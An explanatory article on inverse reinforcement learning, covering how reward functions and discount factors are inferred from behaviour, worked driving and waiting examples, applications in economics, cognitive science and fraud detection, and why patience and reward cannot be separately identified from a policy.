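# Inverse reinforcement learning as an explanation of behaviour, and the role of the discount factor

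## What are inverse reinforcement learning and the discount factor?

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of methods that infer a reward function from an agent's behaviour. The reward function gives each state and action a number for how much the agent wants or dislikes it in itself. These methods reverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a programmer supplies the rewards and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. *Learning the Discount Factor in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, 2023) lists applications to taxi drivers, table tennis players, pigeons and worms. Researchers often read the inferred function, called the recovered reward, as an account of why the agent acted as it did.

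A reward function alone does not determine behaviour, because many choices trade a reward now against a reward later. The discount factor, written γ (economists usually write β), sets how much the later reward counts. It is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a reward once for every time step of delay. Zheng separates the reward function from the discount factor with a variation on the Stanford marshmallow experiment. A child first picks a marshmallow or a pretzel stick, and then either eats it at once or waits fifteen minutes and gets two. The first choice reflects the child's tastes, and the second reflects how the child weighs a later reward against an immediate one.

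### The Markov decision process

The reward and the discount factor are parts of a mathematical model called a Markov decision process, which a drive to work can illustrate. At any moment the driver is in one of five states: at home, on the main road in moving traffic, on the main road in a jam, on the back streets, or at work. In each state she can take one or more actions. At home she can set out by the main road or by the back streets, and after that she can only drive on. Transition probabilities, written p(s′|s, a), give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′. Suppose a step lasts ten minutes and the main road jams on three mornings in ten, while the back streets never jam. Then p(jam | home, main road) is 0.3.

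The reward r(s, a) is −1 for setting out by the back streets, which are narrow and tiresome, −5 for sitting through a jam, and 0 for everything else. A value of γ completes the model. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

A policy, π(a|s), is the rule, possibly with chance in it, by which the driver picks an action in each state. The value of a state is the discounted sum of rewards that she can expect from there onwards:

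$$V_\pi(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big]$$

Here t counts steps, s_t and a_t are the state and action at step t, and 𝔼_π is the average over all possible random outcomes when she follows π. An immediate reward has weight 1, a reward one step away has weight γ, and a reward two steps away has weight γ².

Nobody has to add up this infinite sum term by term. The Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines the best attainable value of each state through the values of the states that can follow it:

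$$V(s)=\max_{a}\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')\Big]$$

The expression in brackets, usually written Q(s, a), is the value of taking action a now and acting as well as possible afterwards. For the driver at home, Q is −1 for the back streets. For the main road it is γ × 0.3 × (−5), or −1.5γ, because the jam, if there is one, comes one step later. With γ at 0.9, the main road is worth −1.35 and she takes the back streets. With γ at 0.5, it is worth −0.75 and she takes the main road. Her dislikes are the same in both cases, and her choice switches at γ = 2/3.

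In larger problems, a computer solves the equation by starting from any guess for V, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result as the next guess. In their survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) explain why this works. Each pass multiplies the distance between any two guesses by at most γ, so when γ is below 1, there is exactly one solution and the guesses converge to it. They converge very slowly when γ is near 1.

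### Soft-optimal choice

An agent that always took the best action would drive the same way every morning. People do not, and a model that gives zero probability to the other route breaks down on the first day that the driver takes it. Many inverse methods therefore assume soft-optimal choice, in which the agent takes better actions more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of their value:

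$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{\exp\{Q(s,a)/\sigma\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{Q(s,a')/\sigma\}}$$

The denominator sums over all actions a′ available in state s, so the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature σ, a positive number, controls how random the behaviour is. With γ at 0.9, the driver takes the back streets on about 59% of mornings when σ is 1 and about 97% when σ is 0.1. As σ shrinks towards zero, her behaviour approaches that of the strict optimiser, and as σ grows, her probability of taking each route approaches 50%.

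An agent that uses the soft choice rule today will also use it tomorrow, and its Q values should account for that. The usual way is to replace the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smoothed version, V(s) = σ log Σ exp{Q(s, a)/σ}, where the sum is again over actions. (The driver has only one real choice, so smoothing doesn't change her Q values.) Rawat and Rust point out that Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 Bayesian approach combined the soft choice rule with the unsmoothed Bellman equation, so its agent plans as if it will make no mistakes later, even though it makes them now.

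A choice rule of this kind, together with the analyst's other assumptions about how the agent plans and discounts, forms the behavioural model, which describes how reward leads to behaviour. Any inverse method has to use this model in reverse to infer reward from behaviour.

### The inverse problem

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces the question behind inverse reinforcement learning to the control theorist Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 which functions a given control law would optimise in a given dynamical system. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, posed the question for learning agents in 1998. In Zheng's version of Russell's statement, the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time, measurements of its sensory inputs and a model of the environment, and must determine the reward function the agent is optimising,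 but not the discount factor.

Two years later, Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, formulated the problem for Markov decision processes as finding the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. Suppose an onlooker sees the driver take the back streets every morning, knows how often the main road jams, and assumes that γ is 0.9. Write c for her dislike of the back streets and j for her dislike of a jam. Her policy is optimal if c is no greater than 0.9 × 0.3 × j, so the onlooker can infer that she minds a jam at least 3.7 times as much as the back streets, but not exactly how much more.

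For a general process with finitely many states, the same reasoning gives a condition in matrix form. Let a₁ stand for whatever action the observed policy takes in each state, P_a for the table of transition probabilities under action a, R for the list of rewards (one per state, in this version) and I for the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)\,(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R\;\succeq\;0$$

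Multiplying the inverse matrix by R gives the value of every state under the observed policy. The full formula therefore requires the observed action to lead, on average, to next states at least as valuable as those reached by any other action. γ is a known quantity in the formula.

Setting every reward to zero satisfies the condition, as do endless other choices. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit Russell's 1998 paper with observing that many rewards fit one behaviour. Ng and Russell used a rule of thumb to choose among these rewards. They looked for one under which the observed action beats the next best by the widest total margin, with a penalty on large rewards because they thought small ones simpler. Linear programming, a standard technique, finds the answer efficiently.

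### Fitting a reward by maximum entropy

Margin rules suit a demonstrator who is clearly and consistently right. In 2008, Brian Ziebart and colleagues introduced the maximum entropy method to handle noisy and sometimes poor decisions. They looked for a reward function that makes the observed behaviour probable.

The method usually starts from features, which are measurable aspects of a state or action: whether this step is on the back streets, say, or in a jam. The reward is a weighted sum of features, and the weights are the unknowns. If τ is a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, φ the list of features and w the list of weights, then the probability of the trajectory is

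$$P(\tau\mid w)=\frac{1}{Z(w)}\exp\Big(\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,w^{\top}\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

where Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all possible trajectories. Every extra unit of discounted reward multiplies a trajectory's probability by the same factor. The exponential follows from a principle. Many probability distributions over trajectories would reproduce the feature totals seen in the data, and this one has the greatest entropy, so it assumes the least beyond what the data require.

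Fitting then means choosing the weights w that make the observed trajectories as likely as possible. The computer starts with initial weights, computes the soft-optimal policy for them, and calculates how much of each feature an agent with that policy would accumulate. It compares these totals with the observed ones and adjusts the weights. If the real driver spends less time in jams than predicted, the weight on jams becomes more negative. At the best fit, the predicted and observed totals agree.

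The trajectory formula is sound only when the outcome of each action is certain. If a jam on the main road occurs at random, the formula treats avoiding it as partly the driver's choice, so the modelled driver is too willing to take risks. As Rawat and Rust explain, Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 by counting only the randomness in the agent's own choices, and the corrected version yields exactly the soft-optimal rule above.

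The factor γ^t in the exponent weakens the effect of later rewards, so under the trajectory formula an agent's choices become more random over time. Zheng notes that the formula agrees with the soft-optimal rule only if the policy can change with time, a condition that the literature seldom mentions.

Ziebart and colleagues applied the method to taxi drivers' route choices in Pittsburgh, and a group working with Google Maps later fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust believe the Google Maps study is the largest published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning.

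Economists were working on much the same problem before Russell posed it, under the name dynamic discrete choice. One of the field's founding texts is John Rust's work of 1987, which extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choices to choices over time. The economists' agent always takes the best action, but she sees a part of her reward that the observer does not. For example, she may have a parcel to drop off near the back streets one morning. If these hidden parts are independent from step to step and follow a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel, or type 1 extreme value, distribution, then the soft-optimal formula gives the probability that a given action is the best one. Both fields therefore use the same choice formula but, as Rawat and Rust stress, they interpret it differently. Economists attribute the randomness to the observer's ignorance. Much of the machine learning literature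 treats it as a preference for varied behaviour, though the two economists doubt that people care about variety for its own sake.

### What the discount factor does

At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. At γ = 1, a reward counts the same however late it comes, so the total over infinitely many steps may not be finite. For values in between, the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1−γ). This sum is the usual definition of the effective horizon, which is roughly how many steps ahead matter to the agent. The horizon is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99, so a small change in γ near 1 can change it a lot.

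Nothing is cut off at that horizon. With γ at 0.9, about 35% of the total weight still lies beyond the tenth step, and with γ at 0.99 about 37% lies beyond the hundredth. Another measure is the delay at which a reward has lost half its weight, log(1/2)/log γ: about 7 steps at 0.9 and about 69 at 0.99. (The term has a rival use. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023), in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mean by it the horizon or discount factor that an algorithm works with while learning, which may differ from the agent's own.)

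All of these figures are in steps, so γ can't be interpreted without knowing how long a step lasts. If each step becomes k times as long, keeping the same degree of patience requires replacing γ with γ^k. For example, a program that controls a video game character, makes one decision per step and five decisions a second, and has a γ of 0.99 has a discount factor of about 0.95 per second. A reward loses half its weight in about fourteen seconds and has about 5% left after a minute. A person with a discount factor of 0.95 per year is very patient, because a reward takes nearly fourteen years to lose half its weight.

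The driver's discount factors would look odd if they applied to her life in general. At a γ of 0.9 per ten-minute step, which was high enough for her to take the back streets, a reward has about half its weight after an hour and about one four-millionth after a day, so she would give up almost nothing this morning for the sake of tomorrow. At 0.5 per step, a reward an hour away has only a sixty-fourth of its weight.

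Most studies fix γ before they look at the behaviour. Zheng writes that researchers often see it as a mathematical convenience that keeps infinite sums finite, and that most pick an arbitrary value. Xu and colleagues describe a known discount factor as part of the classic formulation of the inverse problem and cite many algorithms that assume one. According to Rawat and Rust, economists also often treat the discount factor as known, though they sometimes estimate it. Some accounts barely mention it. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) defines the decision process without γ and then adds that such a factor "may be considered", and *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) omits discounting from the trajectory formula, which amounts to setting γ to 1.

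In practice, analysts rarely know the right discount factor (γ). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) gives the example of clinicians who wean patients at different speeds. A more aggressive practice implies a smaller γ because it prioritizes immediate changes in the patient's state. A minority of researchers have begun to estimate γ along with the reward.

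## Why explain behaviour by a reward function?

An analyst who only wants to know what the driver does each morning can keep a record. Imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, uses that record to estimate how often she takes each action in each state, without assuming that she wants anything. Inferring a reward function takes more computation and stronger assumptions, so it is only worth doing if it provides something that a record or imitation learning can't.

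Ng and Russell (2000) gave two reasons for inferring a reward function from behaviour. Reinforcement learning might be a good model of how people and animals learn, and engineers need a reward function to build a machine that behaves successfully. Rawat and Rust also quote them as saying that a reward function is often "a much more parsimonious description of behavior" than a policy. In chess, for example, the reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, whereas a policy must specify a move for every position that could arise.

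The three numbers in the chess example produce moves only when combined with the rules of the game and an enormous amount of calculation, so the behavioural model contains much of the description that would otherwise be in the policy. Recovered rewards can also be long, as in the Google Maps study. A reward function with a separate entry for every state and action contains more numbers than the policy. Ng and Russell's claim holds when a few features, such as traffic jams and narrow streets, explain choices in many states.

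### Prediction in new circumstances

Suppose σ is 1 and γ is 0.9, so the driver takes the back streets on 59% of mornings. The city then adds a lane, and the main road jams on one morning in ten instead of three in ten. An imitation model fitted before the change still predicts 59%, because it doesn't relate her choice to how often the road jams. An analyst who knows her reward function can recalculate the value of the main road as 0.9 × 0.1 × (−5), or −0.45, against −1 for the back streets, and predict that she will now take the back streets on 37% of mornings.

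Imitation can sometimes do this too. If the old record covers years with many different rates of jamming, the analyst can estimate directly how her choices vary with the rate. Economists call this a "reduced-form" model and contrast it with a "structural" model, which recovers preferences. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that structural models are better at predicting the effects of a change in government policy. Their advantage is greatest when the change has no precedent.

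Rawat and Rust illustrate this with car taxes. Denmark has long had one of the highest tax rates on new cars in the world, and the rate has varied so little that past data contain almost no evidence of how Danes would respond to a lower one. A model that imitated their car buying would reproduce their behaviour under the high tax but could not predict it under a different rate. Gillingham and colleagues (2022), who included Rust, used data from the high-tax years to estimate what consumers want from cars. They put these preferences into a model of the whole market, in which people own and trade cars, and computed where the market would settle under various tax rates. They found that if Denmark cut the tax on new cars and raised the tax on fuel, most citizens would be better off, total revenue from car taxes would rise, and carbon dioxide emissions would fall.

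This forecast comes from a simulation, and only an actual reform could test it directly. Field experiments provide firmer evidence for the general approach. Rawat and Rust report that Todd and Wolpin (2006) and Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026) each fitted a structural model to a control group alone and then accurately predicted how behaviour would change in the treatment group.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) made a similar comparison with four-legged robots, disabling two of the legs after training. A robot trained by a form of imitation learning then failed completely, but one given a reward function recovered by the researchers' own method could learn a new crawling gait.

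A recovered reward carries over to a new environment only if it reflects what the agent wants and not the peculiarities of the environment where the agent was observed. Rawat and Rust give the example of a self-driving car whose designers infer a reward from city traffic without separating the drivers' goals from the peculiarities of city driving. The car may perform well in the city but badly in the countryside, just as a car trained to imitate city drivers would.

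A reward function also makes it possible to compare people. Two drivers may both take the main road on most mornings, one because jams hardly bother her and the other because her stretch of road seldom jams. Their policies look alike, but their rewards differ. (A difference in patience could also account for their behaviour, so this comparison relies on knowing γ.)

Judging who is better off also requires a reward function, because a policy doesn't specify how much anyone gains. Under the smoothed Bellman equation, the new lane raises the value of the driver's starting point by about 0.47, roughly half the reward she loses on a trip through the back streets. Her reward and her neighbour's are in different units, so adding up everyone's gains would require a common measure, such as money, but counting how many people gain, as in the Danish result, does not.

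### How people explain one another

People seem to explain one another's behaviour in much the same way, from infancy. Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022), in *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, describe an experiment in which infants of 12 to 18 months watched an adult write with a marker pen. The pen fell off the table without the adult seeing it, and the adult began to search. The infants pointed to the pen or fetched it, and ignored other objects, although nobody had told them what the adult wanted.

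In 2009, the cognitive scientists Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum modelled this kind of understanding as inverse planning. The observer assumes that the agent acts more or less rationally, works out what an agent with each possible goal would do, and favours the goals that best fit what the agent actually did. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If g is a possible goal and π_g is the policy of a roughly rational agent with that goal, then after seeing n actions the observer should believe in g in proportion to

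$$P(g)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n}\pi_g(a_t\mid s_t)$$

where P(g) is how likely the goal seemed beforehand. The same formula works when g stands for a whole reward function. Suppose a neighbour thinks it equally likely that the driver minds jams a lot (−5) or only a little (−1), while the back streets cost her 1 in either case. Before the new lane opened, and with σ at 1 and γ at 0.9, she would take the back streets on 59% of mornings if she minded jams a lot and on 33% if she minded them a little. After seeing her take the back streets once, the neighbour should put the chance that she minds a lot at 64%. After five such mornings in a row, it should be 95%.

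The observer also has to consider what the agent believes. In a standard test for children, a character called Anne moves an object while another, Sally, is away, and the experimenter asks where Sally will look for it. By about the age of four, typically developing children answer that she will look where it was before. An observer who overlooked her false belief would see her walk to an empty spot and might conclude that she didn't want the object. In 2017, Baker and colleagues extended their approach so that the observer infers beliefs, including false ones, along with desires.

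People's brains may not infer anything like a reward. ToMnet, an artificial neural network (Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2018), models other agents without recovering an explicit reward function, and people might also manage without one, by imitation. *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain* (Collette, Pauli and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment designed to distinguish imitation from reward inference.

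They scanned 43 participants with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which uses changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The participants watched an agent choose between three slot machines that delivered food. Each machine had its own fixed chances of delivering a food the participant liked, one they ranked in the middle and one they liked least. The participants never saw which food came out. On 50 of the 150 trials they chose a machine themselves, knowing that one of these choices would determine what they received to eat at the end.

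Each participant did this with two agents, one with similar tastes in food to their own and one with opposite tastes. The agents were computer programs, though the participants believed they were real people. Before watching an agent play, the participants learned its tastes by watching it choose between foods. They solved only part of the inverse problem, because they already knew what the agent liked and only had to infer from its choices what the machines delivered. The agent's patience hardly mattered, since its choices didn't affect which machines came up next.

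Copying works well with the like-minded agent but badly with the dissimilar one. An imitator could reverse the dissimilar agent's ranking of the machines, but any confusion in doing so should make it choose its worst machine instead of its best, without changing how often it chooses the middle one. Participants instead chose their best machine about equally often with either agent, but with the dissimilar agent they chose the worst machine more often and the middle one less often. Collette and colleagues then fitted several models to the choices. A model that inferred each machine's chances of delivering each food fitted better than imitation for almost every participant, even when the imitation model could reverse the values it had copied.

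In the scans, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex rose with the value of the observed choice to the agent, for both agents. Earlier studies had linked this region to reasoning about other minds. The researchers found no region that tracked the choice's value to the participant instead. Participants with a stronger signal for the dissimilar agent tended to learn more from that agent (correlation 0.39). These correlations don't show that the region performs the inference. The behavioural result is stronger evidence, although it only ranks the models the researchers compared.

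### Cultural values and payment fraud

Two recent studies show how researchers use a recovered reward. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a machine could learn how altruistic a group of people is by watching them. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 as Latino, to play a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Each participant controlled a chef making onion soup, with onions close to the stove. A second chef, controlled by a computer, had to walk much further for onions. Participants could leave onions for the other chef on a bridge between the two kitchens, but this took time away from making their own soup.

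In the first round, which lasted a minute, the Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and the White participants shared 0.14. The difference was not statistically significant in the third round, when they played the same role again.

From the first round, the researchers extracted 2,958 short sequences, each lasting from when a participant picked up an onion until they put it down. They fitted a separate reward function to each group, using the maximum entropy method with a small neural network. On a scale where an onion in one's own pot is worth 1, an onion in the other chef's hands was worth 0.27 in the Latino group's reward function and 0.08 in the White group's.

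The researchers then used these reward functions in six new kitchen layouts, and in all of them the Latino group's function placed a higher relative value on sharing. They also applied the functions to a different problem, in which an agent with a regular income decides at each step whether to give a unit of money to a poorer agent. To do this, they relabelled the features by hand, changing "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource". The agent with the Latino group's reward function donated more often. A model that only imitated how people carry onions could not be used to predict donations of money. No people played the donation game, so nobody knows whether the Latino group would donate more, and Oliveira and colleagues recommend testing this.

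It is also unclear how much of the difference was cultural. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers mention gender as another influence on sharing. The reward functions measure the difference between the groups but can't be used to identify its cause. The stakes were also low, because participants received the same payment however many soups they delivered.

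In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) studied fraudsters, who are unlikely to explain their own behaviour. The data covered about 26 million payments by 1.29 million users and came from Ant International, a payments company where most of the researchers worked or had internships. In their model, the state is a user's payment history, including whether each payment succeeded. An action is the next payment, including the card, the device, the amount and the time since the last attempt. The reward is a weighted sum of features, some of which combine an action with the outcome before it, such as switching cards but keeping the same device after a rejection. They set the discount factor γ to 1.

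They mainly wanted to generate realistic examples of fraud for training fraud detectors. In a 30-day trial on live payments, they measured the share of all fraud that fell within the 2% of payments a detector ranked as riskiest. The extra examples raised this share from 40.66% to 43.85% for one detector and from 41.79% to 44.63% for another. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and avoided losses of $9,738. Plain imitation produced sequences that resembled real fraud more closely on four of five measures, but in an offline test those sequences slightly reduced the share of fraud that the company's main detector caught in its top 2%.

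He and colleagues also used the reward function to interpret fraudsters' behaviour. In one real sequence, it assigned high scores to a stretch in which someone rapidly tried the same amount on several cards after rejections, then did the same with a lower amount. The researchers turned this pattern into a rule and searched for it in other sequences. It matched 35 of 885 fraudulent sequences and 4 of 1,604 legitimate ones, so it is a real sign of fraud but covers only about 4% of fraudulent sequences.

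This reward function mostly describes tactics. A fraudster presumably switches cards after a rejection to get the money, not because they like switching cards. Strictly speaking, the number assigned to card switching is therefore the action's value rather than its reward.

### Is the reward function only an "as if" summary?

A sceptic can accept all these results and still deny that a reward function explains anything. On this view, agents behave as if they were maximising a reward, but nothing inside them corresponds to it. The driver takes the back streets because of processes in her brain, and a formula that summarises her choices is not one of those processes. Many economists would not see this as a problem. In 1953 Milton Friedman argued that one can predict an expert billiard player's shots by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, whether or not he does.

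The sceptic has some mathematical support. Rawat and Rust describe a reward function that fits any behaviour perfectly, r(s, a) = log π(a|s), the logarithm of the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. When σ = 1, this reward makes the value of every state zero for any γ, so the future has no effect on the calculation and the soft-optimal rule returns exactly the observed policy. For the driver, the reward would be −0.53 for the back streets and −0.88 for the main road, which only restates how often she took each route.

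People naturally explain behaviour by goals, but this is little reassurance that those explanations are correct. Langley and colleagues describe a study in which participants watched animations of two moving triangles. Some of the movements led participants to describe the triangles as having mental states, for instance as bouncing up and down happily.

A good fit is therefore no evidence that an agent has the fitted reward. A better test is whether a reward function fitted in one setting predicts behaviour in another. The logarithmic reward fails this test for the driver, because it still gives 59% after the new lane opens. If her original reward correctly predicts the fall to 37%, it has captured something about her that stayed the same while her behaviour changed. If she had only been following a neighbour's advice to use the back streets, she might have kept using them, and the prediction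 would have failed.

Success would still leave open what the stable thing is. She might plan each trip, or she might have a habit that adjusts after a few good mornings on the main road. To claim that a reward causes her choices, a researcher needs evidence from inside the agent, or an experiment that changes the supposed reward and observes whether the choices follow. (Whether such a cause would also be her reason for acting is a further question.)

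The strength of the objection therefore depends on what a researcher claims. Economists mainly want to predict how people will respond to a new policy, and an "as if" model is enough for this if it passes tests like the field experiments. Their claims about welfare need more, because two reward functions that fit the same behaviour equally well may imply different answers about who gains from a reform. Rawat and Rust cite Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), who found that predictions of both behaviour and welfare can be sensitive to the assumptions used to choose between such functions, although some important classes of prediction are not.

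Cognitive scientists who study inverse planning claim that observers understand other people by inferring what they want. The slot machine experiment is the right kind of evidence for this claim because it compares inferring what others want with imitating them. But its agents kept a running value for each machine only because the researchers had programmed them to, so the experiment provides no evidence that the people we observe have reward functions.

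Engineers can claim the least about the agent they learn from. Christiano and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that it isn't clear what reward would train a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. Human demonstrations offer a way to find one that works. Engineers then need to show that the resulting machine performs well, especially in conditions the demonstrations didn't cover. The Google Maps researchers reported that route quality improved by 16–24%, and this result doesn't depend on any traveller having such a reward function in mind.

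Some engineering studies also make claims about people. Oliveira and colleagues describe what their agents learned as cultural values. He and colleagues say their reward function captures fraudsters' preferences, and they give fraud analysts cues from it. Neither simulated donations nor a better fraud detector can establish these claims.

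## Can a patient and an impatient agent behave in the same way?

A patient and an impatient agent can behave in exactly the same way. Suppose an observer knows that the driver takes the back streets on 59% of mornings and that doing so carries a penalty of 1 for her. If he assumes that γ is 0.9, he will conclude that her penalty for a jam is 5. If he assumes that γ is 0.5, he will conclude that it is 9, because 0.9 × 0.3 × 5 and 0.5 × 0.3 × 9 both equal 1.35. He can't determine which assumption is right by watching her for longer.

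A smaller example, adapted from Zheng, makes the trade easier to follow. An agent can take a reward of 1 and stop. Alternatively it can wait, which costs 1 now and brings a prize R one step later, after which it gets nothing more. Taking is worth 1 and waiting is worth −1 + γR. If R is 3, the agent should wait only if γ exceeds 2/3. Waiting is worth 1.7 at γ = 0.9 and −0.7 at γ = 0.1. (Zheng's table prints 0.1 for the latter, but the agent should take the 1 either way.)

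The same arithmetic shows that two agents with different discount factors can act alike if their rewards also differ. A strict optimiser waits whenever γR is greater than 2, so an agent with γ = 0.9 waits for any prize above about 2.2, and one with γ = 0.3 waits for any prize above about 6.7. An observer who sees either agent wait every time learns only that γR is at least 2.

Soft-optimal behaviour reveals more, because how often the agent waits depends on how much better waiting is. With σ at 1, as it will be throughout this example, the logarithm of the odds of waiting is the difference between the two values:

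$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{wait})}{\pi(\text{take})}=(-1+\gamma R)-1=\gamma R-2$$

An agent with γ = 0.9 and R = 3 has log-odds of 0.7, and so does an agent with γ = 0.3 and R = 9. Both wait about 67% of the time, as does any agent for which γR is 2.7. An observer can therefore learn the product of γ and R as precisely as the amount of data allows, but learns nothing about either number separately. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that if two reward functions produce exactly the same behaviour, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them. (A prize two steps away would separate these two agents, but this experiment doesn't include one.)

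### Converting a reward from one discount factor to another

Adjusting the prize works here because the agent has only one real choice. In a larger problem, many choices may lead to the same prize after different delays, and a new prize that corrects one of them would usually upset the others. A more general method is to adjust the reward of every action. Suppose that an agent with reward r and discount factor γ has the value function V. For any other discount factor γ′ below 1, define a new reward

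$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+(\gamma-\gamma')\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

An agent with reward r′ and discount factor γ′ behaves exactly like the original one. If the new agent also assigns the value V to every next state, its Q value for an action is r′ plus γ′ times the average of V(s′). The two terms in γ′ cancel, leaving r plus γ times the average of V(s′), which is the original agent's Q value. The value of a state depends only on the Q values of the actions available there, so V satisfies the new agent's Bellman equation. That equation has only one solution when γ′ is below 1, so V is the new agent's true value function. The two agents therefore have the same Q values and the same policy. This holds for strict optimisers and for soft-optimal agents with the same σ.

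Put less formally, a less patient agent gives too little weight to the next state, and the new reward makes up the shortfall immediately.

In the waiting example, the patient agent has γ = 0.9 and R = 3. Waiting leads to a state with value 3, and the value is 0 once everything is over. The conversion therefore changes only the reward for waiting, from −1 to −1 + (0.9 − γ′) × 3. The reward for taking stays at 1 and the prize stays at 3. The table compares this with the simpler method of keeping the reward for waiting at −1 and adjusting the prize.

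| Assumed discount factor | Reward for the waiting step if the prize is 3 | Prize if the waiting step costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | 5.4 |
| 0.3 | +0.8 | 9 |
| 0.1 | +1.4 | 27 |
| 0 | +1.7 | no prize is large enough |

All these combinations, apart from the missing entry, produce an agent that waits 67% of the time. An agent with γ = 0 ignores the prize, so if the step has a reward of −1, it waits only 12% of the time, however large the prize is.

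The reward for the waiting step changes sign at a discount factor of about 0.57. An analyst who assumes 0.6 will recover a reward of −0.1 and conclude that the agent slightly dislikes waiting but puts up with it for the prize. One who assumes 0.5 will recover +0.2 and conclude that the agent slightly enjoys waiting. Neither has fitted the data incorrectly. At γ′ = 0 the converted reward equals the original Q value, 1.7, because the immediate reward now includes all the future value the agent expected.

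Assuming too much patience distorts the reward in the opposite direction. Take the impatient agent, with γ = 0.3, a prize of 9 and a true reward of −1 for the waiting step. If the analyst knows the size of the prize but assumes that γ is 0.9, the recovered reward for that step is −1 + (0.3 − 0.9) × 9, or −6.4. The analyst needs this exaggerated penalty to explain why an agent assumed to be patient doesn't wait more often. Zheng warns that assuming a large γ for a short-sighted agent may produce a reward that is hard to interpret, and this is one way that can happen.

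When outcomes are uncertain, the conversion uses the average value of the next state. If an analyst converts the driver's reward from γ = 0.9 to γ = 0.5, the penalty for a jam stays at 5, but setting out by the main road now has a penalty of 0.4 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.6. The analyst would report that the driver dislikes the main road itself, even on mornings when it is clear. The driver's actual reward for setting out that way is 0, and the 0.6 comes entirely from jams she might meet later.

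### Every reward that fits one policy

The conversion starts from a reward that is already known. An observer has only the policy, and would like to know everything that could have produced it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, answered this for soft-optimal agents. With σ at 1, the rewards that fit a policy π at discount factor γ are exactly those of the form

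$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a|s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v(s')$$

where v is any function that gives each state a number. For other temperatures, σ multiplies the logarithm.

Half of the proof shows that every reward that fits the behaviour must have the form given by the formula. For a soft-optimal agent, log π(a|s) equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and solving for r gives the formula, where v is the agent's value function V.

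The other half shows that every choice of v works. Suppose v is the agent's value function. Adding γ times the average of v(s′) to the formula gives Q(s, a) = log π(a|s) + v(s). The right-hand side of the smoothed Bellman equation is then the logarithm of the sum of π(a|s) × exp{v(s)} over all actions, which equals v(s) because the probabilities add up to 1. The equation has only one solution, so v is the value function, and the soft-optimal rule gives back π.

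Cao and colleagues also explain the result by counting. With n states and k actions in each, a reward function contains nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1), because the probabilities in each state must add to 1. This leaves n numbers, one for each state, that the observer can choose freely.

In the waiting example, an observer who sees the agent wait 67% of the time knows that log π is −0.40 for waiting and −1.10 for taking. It is 0 for collecting the prize, since the agent can do nothing else there. If the value is 0 at the end, the observer still has to choose v for the starting state and the prize state. Choosing 2.10 and 3, with γ at 0.9, gives the patient agent's rewards of 1 for taking, −1 for waiting and 3 for the prize. Choosing 2.10 and 9, with γ at 0.3, gives the impatient agent's rewards.

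The formula gives a full set of rewards for every γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1. If nothing restricts the reward function, any soft-optimal policy, even one that looks far-sighted, is compatible with any degree of patience. The conversion formula converts between these sets by keeping v fixed and changing γ.

Setting v to 0 everywhere removes the only term that contains γ and leaves r = log π, the reward the sceptic used. This reward is therefore in the set for every discount factor. In the waiting example, it is −0.40 for waiting, −1.10 for taking and 0 for the prize, and an agent with these rewards waits 67% of the time whether γ is 0 or 0.99.

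Cao and colleagues argue that many versions of the maximum entropy method tacitly assume a myopic agent, because the trajectory formula without discounting implies that the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This implication holds if those exponentials add up to the same total in every state, but not in general. In the waiting example, the undiscounted formula compares the total rewards of the two trajectories, which are 1 for taking and −1 + 3 = 2 for waiting. It counts the prize in full, so it describes a perfectly patient agent.

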